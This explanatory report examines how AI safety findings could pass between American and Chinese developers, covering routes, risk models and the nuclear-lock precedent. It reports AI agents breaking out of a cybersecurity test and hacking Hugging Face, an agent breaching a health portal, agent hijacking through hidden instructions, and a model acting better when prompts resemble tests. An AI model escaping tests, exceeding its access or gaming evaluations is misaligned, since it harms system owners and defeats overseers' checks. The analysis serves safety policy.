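# Sharing AI safety findings between American and Chinese developers

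## What a safety finding is and how it could travel between the two countries

A safety finding is any result about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm, by accident or through misuse, or about how to prevent that harm. Examples include test results, previously unseen failures and new safety methods. Companies in the United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, so a finding by a company in one country often concerns systems that companies in the other are building or will soon build. Whether the finding reaches them depends on choices by the company that holds it, the two governments and the people who would receive it.

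### The developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the main American competitors at the frontier, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei maintain model families alongside their other businesses, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026. A Chinese developer therefore has to reach only about three companies to warn the main American frontier developers, while an American developer would have to reach dozens in China.

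Most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models private. Both sides have exceptions. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's interface, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as free to download.

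An American tester can examine most Chinese models without asking anyone, because the weights can be downloaded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But when an open-weight developer learns of a fault, it cannot alter the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that controls access to its model can change the safeguards.

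Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That comparison uses model data up to December 2025. A year later, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months.

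Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese developers may be training towards the published tests, possibly without meaning to. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3% in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), but that figure compares scores on a single benchmark. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best American model scored 65 on a different index and the best Chinese one scored 47. Neither score gap converts neatly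 into months, and secret questions are harder to train for, so six months is probably the low end.

If an American developer discovers that its newest model can do something dangerous, Chinese developers will probably have a model with the same ability some months later, and the finding is most useful to them before then. For cyberattack skills, that gap may be short. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. Useful findings could also come from China. Chinese developers have accidents and attackers of their own, and people all over the world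 run and modify their models, so some faults may well surface in Chinese models first.

### Five kinds of finding

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system malfunctions, acts outside its instructions or is misused. Lim and Kok (2026) recount in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack began when a model broke out of a cybersecurity test. Hall adds that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the American commercial models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

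A *dangerous-capability result* shows that a model can do something seriously harmful, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. A recent example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes gave Moonshot's model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and never gained full control of a target. The institutes also tested it on a simulated break-in to a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere.

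A *newly observed failure of alignment* concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Alignment is the match between a system's behaviour and its developer's intentions. Suppose a developer notices that its model behaves well when a prompt resembles a test but less well in ordinary use. Nobody has been harmed and the model has no new skill, but every earlier test of it is now less trustworthy. Other developers who train models in a similar way would want to check theirs for the same problem.

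A *security vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. One example is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, and the agent that reads it carries them out. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, but an automated search for attacks tailored to the model succeeded against it sooner than against the American closed models. Anyone who has an attack that works on one developer's agents has good reason to try it on every other developer's.

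A *protective method* prevents or limits harm. Some American developers use classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material in a particular field, alongside their models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, so better screening would clearly be useful to Z.ai. It would help mainly on Z.ai's own service, because people who download the model and run it themselves can leave the classifiers out.

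A single event can produce several kinds of safety finding. The Hugging Face attack was an incident that also provided evidence about what the agents could do, how they behaved without supervision and where the test environment leaked. A developer might release one of those findings and withhold the rest, because they differ in how quickly a rival needs them, how much they expose and what else a rival could do with them.

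| Kind of finding | Urgency | Reasons for secrecy | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Hours or days while it continues; weeks for the lessons | Embarrassment, legal liability, details of internal systems | Mostly defensive |
| Dangerous-capability result | Months, until the rival's models catch up | The techniques that drew out the ability | Shows which abilities are within reach |
| Alignment failure | Before the rival's next training run or release | May reveal how the developer trains its models | Mostly defensive, though it can also make products more reliable |
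| Security vulnerability | Days, until a repair exists | A description can double as instructions for an attack | Equally good for repair and for attack |
| Protective method | Usually low | Commercial value; attackers can study it to get round it | High, and sometimes dual-use: it can improve capability as well as safety |

Governments face a milder version of the same problem with friendly countries. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts safety institutes' information into what they should share by default, what they should decide case by case, and what they should share only when trust is strong. The proposal covers an international network of such institutes, but the paper warns that even there, sharing could leak capabilities and damage relations with industry. Commercial and strategic rivals would presumably share less by default.

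An evaluator can often release part of a finding. CAISI published how frequently GLM-5.2 answered its biological questions but kept the questions private. Withholding such details makes a finding harder to believe, because the developer, in this case Z.ai, cannot rerun the test to check the result.

### From discovery to action

Before a warning changes anything at a rival company, seven things have to happen.

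Someone must first notice a problem, and outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai may not have run such tests, or it may have run them and not released the results.

The developer must then decide to release the finding. Companies' written promises to do so are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only half marks for information sharing because its language was vague. The company "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, and "may also consider" telling other organisations. AI companies also promised the White House in 2023 to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to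 the White House?* (2025) set a standard for judging that promise which counted only information beyond what a company had already made public.

The law must permit the finding's release, which depends on export controls in the United States and secrecy rules in China. There must also be a way to send it, and someone suitable to read it when it arrives. Leading Chinese developers have far fewer people available for this than American ones. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

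Readers must also believe the finding. In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and weaker than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the German news site The Decoder, remarked that the agency probably had a political agenda. Chinese developers are probably at least as suspicious, particularly since September, when three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models' outputs. China called the accusation groundless.

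Finally, the company has to act: repair the fault, add a safeguard, change a training run or delay a release.

A finding can "reach" a rival in three senses. It is *available* if the rival's staff could obtain it by looking, *read* if someone whose job it concerns has understood it, and *acted on* if the company does something differently as a result. The Kimi K3 assessment became available to Moonshot on 23 July 2026, when it appeared on a public American government website, but we can't tell from this whether Moonshot's engineers studied it. Even if a later Kimi model refused to write exploits, Moonshot might have made that change for its own reasons. Outsiders can establish availability much more easily than action, so they may be tempted to treat evidence that a finding was available as evidence that the company acted on it.

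### The routes

A finding could cross by any of six routes:

- **Publication:** a developer or tester posts a paper, a report or a system card, the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model.
- **Direct notice:** whoever finds a fault writes to the developer of the affected model.
- **Industry bodies:** companies pass findings through associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, founded by four American developers, or China's CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions.
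- **Governments:** a company informs its own government, which informs the other government, which informs its companies.
- **Scientist dialogues:** experts from both countries compare findings at unofficial meetings.
- **Personal contact:** a researcher tells a former colleague, classmate or co-author.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes substantial cooperation between American and Chinese academics, some in industry and very little between the two governments, whose leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries, although most American AI safety research has no foreign co-author. In September 2026 the American government proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Lim and Kok point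 out that the system does not include private companies.

The choice of channel also depends on the kind of finding. Publication suits a protective method but is a poor way to report an unrepaired vulnerability, because attackers could learn of it too. An incident in progress leaves no time for a conference paper or the next scientists' meeting.

### How the odds combine

Some invented numbers show why a warning can fail even when every step looks likely to succeed. Suppose that a developer has already noticed a problem, which leaves six steps: release, legal permission, carriage, reading, belief and action. Suppose too that each succeeds 80% of the time, provided that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that the warning leads to action is then

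0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. One bad step does disproportionate damage. If the chance of release falls to 20% and the others stay put, the total drops below 7%, and making some other step certain to succeed brings it back only to about 8%.

Using several routes raises the chance that a finding gets through. With three independent routes, each with a 0.26 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.26)³, or about 60%. Real routes are not independent, though. If the developer's lawyers forbid disclosure, the finding can't be shared by letter, at a conference or through an industry body. If the recipient distrusts anything from the other country, a second copy by another route may not help. To allow for this, let *s* be the chance of passing the steps that all routes share, *r* the chance of passing the remaining steps on any one route,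 and *n* the number of routes. The total chance is then *s* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ), which can never exceed *s*.

| Steps that all routes share | One route | Two routes | Three routes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% | 60% | 100% |
| Release and legal permission | 26% | 42% | 51% | 64% |
| Release, legal permission, belief and action | 26% | 36% | 39% | 41% |

The actual situation probably lies between the last two rows. Whether a finding is believed depends partly on the route, since a trusted former colleague may persuade people whom a government agency would not. If the model is open-weight, an outside tester may also find the same fault independently, even if the developer stays silent. But when the routes share most of their obstacles, adding more routes soon helps little. In the bottom row, a fourth route would raise the total from 39% to 40%, while increasing the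 chance of release from 80% to 90% would raise it to 44%.

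## Deciding whether a finding is safe to give to a rival

A developer that finds something alarming has to judge whether telling a rival would make its own country safer. The self-interested case for telling rests on four premises: an accident in the rival's country could harm the developer's own, the rival doesn't already have the finding, the rival would use it to reduce the risk, and that reduction would outweigh any capability the rival gains. Concern for the rival's citizens is a further reason to share, but governments and companies rarely act on it alone.

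### The four premises

AI accidents can cross borders because agents work over the internet. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. But most AI failures do harm only in the country where they happen, as when a chatbot gives patients in Chengdu bad medical advice. Amodei also acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. The developer therefore has to check, for each finding, whether the failure it concerns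 could cause harm across borders. The case for this looks strongest for autonomous agents, cyberattack skills and help with biological weapons.

The second premise, that the rival lacks the finding, may not hold for long. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably end up discovering most of what American researchers do. RAND treats this as an argument against secrecy and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. The likelihood of rediscovery also weakens the case for sharing, since a warning helps little if the rival is about to find the fault anyway. But the warning is useful if the rival would need six months to find the fault and plans to release a model in three. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says that research on frontier AI safety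 is well established in the United States and newer in China, though he thinks future breakthroughs may just as well come from China.

Whether a finding is safe to give to a rival depends partly on whether the rival would use it to reduce risk. RAND compares safety findings to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. A developer with more controllable AI might put it into weapons or power stations where it would previously have held back. American officials had similar worries about giving Pakistan permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Commercial pressure also discourages caution. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) that if he held up model training, other companies' models would still develop. Someone with that view might welcome a fix for a safety problem but probably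 wouldn't argue for delaying training.

Sheehan replies that each country will reduce risks for its own security, so neither has to trust the other's intentions. This argument is persuasive for accidents, because a developer that loses control of its agents is likely to be among the first victims. It is less persuasive for a skill that the rival's government might want to use against foreigners.

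The most serious objection to the fourth premise, that the safety gain exceeds the gain in capability, is that many safety methods are dual-use. RAND gives three examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and the method works equally well whether the raters favour free speech or Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train models to help with them. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but are useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese developers are.

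RAND therefore prefers to keep talks off technical matters and suggests topics such as risk-management procedures and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. But the dual-use objection applies mainly to methods, and many findings can be useful without an accompanying method.

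### Which areas of research are safest

Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and 20 colleagues examine the risks more closely in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They name four things that could go wrong when rivals work together:

- The work could advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including their harmful abilities.
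- It could help the rival more than the country that shares.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, may require someone to describe that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then give four areas of research a preliminary rating for each risk.

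| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations: tests of capability and safety | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
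| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because writing them mostly means setting down what all parties already know. Verification methods are nearly as safe. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model does not improve the model, and the parties can agree beforehand on what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Still, an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner might build a backdoor into a verification tool so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

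Infrastructure carries the most risk because the same computers and software can serve almost any purpose. Evaluations carry more risk than protocols or verification for two reasons. Testers who look for biological or cyber dangers need specialist knowledge that governments guard. They also need techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and these can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" raised models' performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some products.

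These ratings concern joint research, and the researchers deliberately leave out its specific benefits, which matters for safety findings. Protocols are the safest area because both sides already know their contents, so working on them together also passes on the least new information. A warning is useful because it tells the recipient something new. Joint work on protocols would help later. If both countries used the same definition of an AI incident and had agreed what a report should contain, a developer could write a warning faster and reveal less by mistake.

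Dangerous-capability results, which a rival would badly need to know about, fall under evaluations. No risk rating for evaluations exceeds moderate, though, and Bucknall and colleagues say that countries need not avoid the riskier areas. They also identify safer work within those areas. For example, testers can check whether a model produces false or biased content without knowing anything about weapons, and rivals could compare ways of testing the systems that monitor AI without testing the models themselves.

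### Sheehan's test

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more open to technical exchange than RAND. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country keeps building AI and works on the risks for its own reasons, while the two exchange information about emerging threats and about how to detect and limit dangerous capabilities. He would do this through government talks and use unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects. He doesn't expect binding agreements, and he would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would achieve nothing.

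One proposed rule of thumb for individual techniques is that if a method would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides can discuss general approaches to testing instead. For instance, they might explain how they decide which models to test for help with designing pathogens, but not reveal the test questions.

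The rule is easy to apply only when one percentage is much larger than the other, because neither has a clear meaning. Cutting a model's dangerous answers by a quarter doesn't cut the chance of a catastrophe by a quarter. A 2% rise in capability might be trivial, or it might let an agent finish an attack that it previously abandoned halfway. RLHF would have been a hard case because it improved both safety and performance.

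### Whether a lead is itself a safety asset

Some people think that the American lead makes AI safer, and that shortening it would therefore harm safety as well as business. Amodei wants developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up. However, Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei writes that being overtaken would pose "grave danger", because those projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing and might in any case come to dominate democracies militarily. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favours a longer lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage.

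On this view, a six-month lead gives American developers about 26 weeks they can use for safety work. Sharing a finding that lets a Chinese developer catch up by two weeks leaves them 24. That loss matters when the finding is a method that speeds up development. A warning alone would usually shorten the lead much less, though it might still save the rival a failed training run.

Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead also supports some sharing. If Chinese developers are going to run risks that American companies know how to prevent, explaining how to prevent them might remove part of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for coordination with China on AI safety alongside firm export controls, and he notes that other companies can adopt published safety innovations. Kumari reports that he would accept agreements with China only if each side could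 verify them, or if breaking them would bring no existential military advantage. A one-off warning meets that condition because the recipient makes no promise that it could break.

Bauschard doubts that the American lead offers as much protection as Amodei supposes. He asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and he argues that an overwhelming lead could tempt China to act before the advantage became permanent. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, sees American control as the danger because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. A Chinese developer deciding whether to warn an American one has no lead to protect, but admitting a fault might put off foreign customers or give American officials new grounds for restrictions.

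Relations between the two governments also limit what developers can share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September 2026 summit that its limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was more ambitious and urged the two governments to find a way to share AI research. If McGuire is right, a developer that handed over a valuable method might provoke a backlash that made even simple warnings harder to send.

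### A worked example

This example combines these considerations using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an accident in the rival's country spills over and does 100 units of harm to the developer's country. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit a year. A finding that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by 0.5 units a year. If sharing the finding also strengthens the rival, and this does 0.2 units of harm a year, the net gain is 0.3 units a year.

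Suppose the rival feels safer and deploys its systems 60% more widely. If the chance of an accident grows in proportion, it rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. The finding then saves only 0.2 units, which the competitive loss cancels entirely.

| What happens | Yearly chance of accident | Expected loss | Saving | Competitive cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the finding | 1% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
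| Developer shares; deployment unchanged | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Developer shares; rival deploys 60% more | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Developer shares; rival deploys 100% more | 1% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

More generally, let *L* be the expected yearly loss without sharing, *e* the fraction of the risk that the finding removes, *d* the proportional increase in deployment and *c* the competitive cost. Then

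net gain = *L* × [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 + *d*)] − *c*.

Even if sharing does not hurt the developer's competitive position, it has no net benefit once *d* reaches *e*/(1 − *e*). If a finding removes half the risk, the rival would have to double its deployment to undo the benefit. If it removes nine-tenths, deployment would have to grow tenfold. But if it removes only a quarter, which is a generous reading of Sheehan's example, an increase of one-third is enough. Weak safeguards are therefore the most dangerous to share, particularly if the rival thinks they are strong. RAND has a similar worry about military systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable.

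A real developer would struggle to estimate any of these quantities, especially *d*. Some of the extra deployment would probably have happened anyway, and the developer shouldn't attribute that part to the finding.

### Separating the warning from the method

A protective method may encourage a rival to deploy more, but a warning gives it a reason to be careful. Suppose the developer in the example sends only a warning. The rival runs its own tests and removes 30% of the risk, less than the full method would have, while the competitive loss falls to 0.02 units. The net gain is 0.28 units, almost as much as before. If the warning also persuades the rival to deploy 10% less, the gain rises to 0.35 units.

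How cleanly a developer can separate the two depends on the kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | What the warning could contain | What the developer could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | What the system did and which type of control failed | Details of internal systems and unrepaired flaws |
| Dangerous-capability result | What the model could do, and roughly how capable it was overall | The prompts, tools and test questions that drew out the ability |
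| Alignment failure | The behaviour and the conditions in which it appears | The training recipe |
| Security vulnerability | The affected product and the severity | The working attack, except from whoever must repair the flaw |
| Protective method | That a type of safeguard worked, and how well | The code, training data and trained classifier |

Protective methods are the hardest findings to separate into parts that are safe to share and parts that aren't, because the method is most of the finding. Even a bare warning reveals to the rival that an ability is within reach, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build it. A developer may therefore do better to report that its model passed a threshold than to publish the score.

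A developer could take the decision in this order:

1. **Could the problem, if it occurred in the rival's systems, harm people in other countries?** If not, the self-interested case for sharing is weak.
2. **Is the rival likely to run into the problem before it discovers it independently?** If so, the warning is urgent.
3. **Can the warning be separated from the method?** If it can, send the warning and keep the method. If it can't, share the method only if the safety gain would clearly exceed the competitive cost even after the rival had deployed more. In doubtful cases, discuss general approaches.
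4. **What is the least detail that still lets the recipient act?** Start with the vaguest version and add facts until an engineer at the other company would know what to check.

Suppose that an American developer's agents have escaped from a closed test through a server meant only for downloading software. The developer could tell a Chinese engineer, "Our agents escaped through the software download server, so check what yours can reach." The engineer could start work right away, and the message reveals neither how the developer trained the agents nor the commands the agents used. "Our agents escaped from a closed test" would leave the engineer with too many places to check, and "Advanced agents can be dangerous" would give the engineer nothing to do. The message about the server may be harder to believe because it is so short, so the developer might have to add some evidence of the escape,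 such as an edited log.

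## How nuclear weapons safety was shared with rivals

During the Cold War, the United States had to decide whether to help other countries keep their nuclear weapons under control. It told the Soviet Union about the coded locks on its own weapons, coached France, turned China down, and later gave Pakistan equipment for guards but no locks. These decisions are probably the closest precedent for sharing AI safety findings with a rival, though researchers disagree about why some attempts worked and others failed.

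### How the lock works

A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes for such a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a single deranged person from using the weapon
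- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from using the weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle
- to make the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the equipment available in 1962 would protect against deranged individuals and deter unauthorised use by troops. Protecting against seizure would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet.

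The early locks were simple. Long-range missile warheads and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that opened when it received a preset number. On bombs that couldn't easily take one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. Commanders could keep the number at headquarters or, in an emergency, release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. This was the broadest of Wiesner's five options, and he expected it to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

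The American military strongly opposed the locks at first, according to slides by a computer scientist who worked from public sources (Bellovin, 2004, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*). Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and feared a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They accepted the locks because they could then station weapons near the front line without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The work took much longer than Wiesner had planned, and some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974.

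### Telling the Soviet Union

Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing without orders. Such a launch could have killed millions of Americans and started a war that neither government had chosen, so the United States had a selfish reason to want similar controls on Soviet weapons.

The Kennedy administration passed on the idea of coded locks through public speeches, scientists' meetings and official contacts. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about the locks at a public conference in Michigan in December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial gatherings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Americans explained what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but kept the designs secret. Because the device was so simple, even this much was useful.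 A Soviet engineer who heard that the Americans were fitting the locks would know that it could be done and that a rival military was willing to accept them.

The United States was recommending a precaution that it hadn't fully adopted. In August 1963, the Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for its own Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*).

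It is unclear how much the Soviet Union used what it heard. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whose study is discussed below, says the Soviet Union adopted similar technology. Bellovin says it declined an American offer of the locks in 1971 because it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer shared control of each weapon. Bellovin's slides give no source for the offer. Both accounts could be true, since the Soviet Union could have refused American locks and built its own, as a suspicious government would probably prefer to do. In that case, we can't easily tell whether Soviet designers acted on the American information or would have built locks anyway.

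### Russia and France

Cooperation with Russia after 1991 went much further. The Soviet collapse had left weapons scientists short of money, and the United States worried about who might get their materials or skills. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited Russia's weapons institutes in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their laboratories share unclassified technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

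*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so a careless remark was unlikely to transform Russia's arsenal. China had conducted only 45 and had more to gain from a leak.

France was an ally, but American law and policy still restricted what it could receive. In the 1970s the two countries found a way to share advice despite these limits, which the political scientist Richard Ullman made public in 1989. French scientists described their designs, and American scientists told them when they were going wrong. This practice, known as negative guidance, let the Americans help without handing over a design. It could still convey a lot, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from 1,024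 (2¹⁰) possibilities.

### China

China asked the United States for its nuclear weapon locks in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought the request back from a visit to China's nuclear test site. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal objection also looks weak, because the treaty bans helping countries make nuclear weapons only if they had not tested one before 1967, and China tested its first in 1964. Bellovin dates a Chinese request to the 1990s, so China may have asked twice. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China instead.

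After a Chinese delegation toured the American weapons laboratories in February 1994, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear blast if the explosive around the nuclear core goes off at any single point. That October, Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. His hosts were particularly interested in weapons safety and basic science.

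Washington approved a narrower programme, which the State Department confined to non-proliferation and to safeguards, the methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies oversaw the laboratories' contacts. The Department of Energy brought in more of its laboratories, and China brought in civilian institutes. Los Alamos gradually lost touch with the Chinese weapons scientists it had spent years getting to know. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for protecting nuclear material.

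The programme ended the following year amid accusations of spying. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Its evidence included documents from an informant who had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995. Hecker describes two reviews of the committee's findings, known as the Cox Report. Scholars at Stanford University found that some of the report's important facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that laboratory contacts could be valuable for safety and wanted them assessed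 separately.

The joint projects can't have been the source of the informant's documents, because they started two years after he came forward. Earlier visits are harder to rule out on dates alone, though Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. Hecker led the laboratory for most of this period and proposed the programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

China then cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian insisted on both words, partly because the Cox Report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists,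 whose friends and relatives now believed they had copied their bombs. No American administration ever wrote the letter.

Civilian cooperation recovered better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes China's weapons sites also benefited, because civilian institutes passed on what they had learned, but he admits the Americans no longer had the direct contacts to confirm how much. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down too. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, co-hosted unofficial talks near Beijing in July to keep experts in touch.

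### Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or rebellious officers might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan secure its arsenal, mostly through equipment and training. The United States did not share its code locks for nuclear weapons. Government lawyers thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented this, and Pakistani officials suspected American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. Pakistan says it has developed its own code locks.

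American policymakers also feared, as RAND notes, that firmer control would encourage Pakistan to keep more of its weapons ready to fire.

### Why some attempts worked

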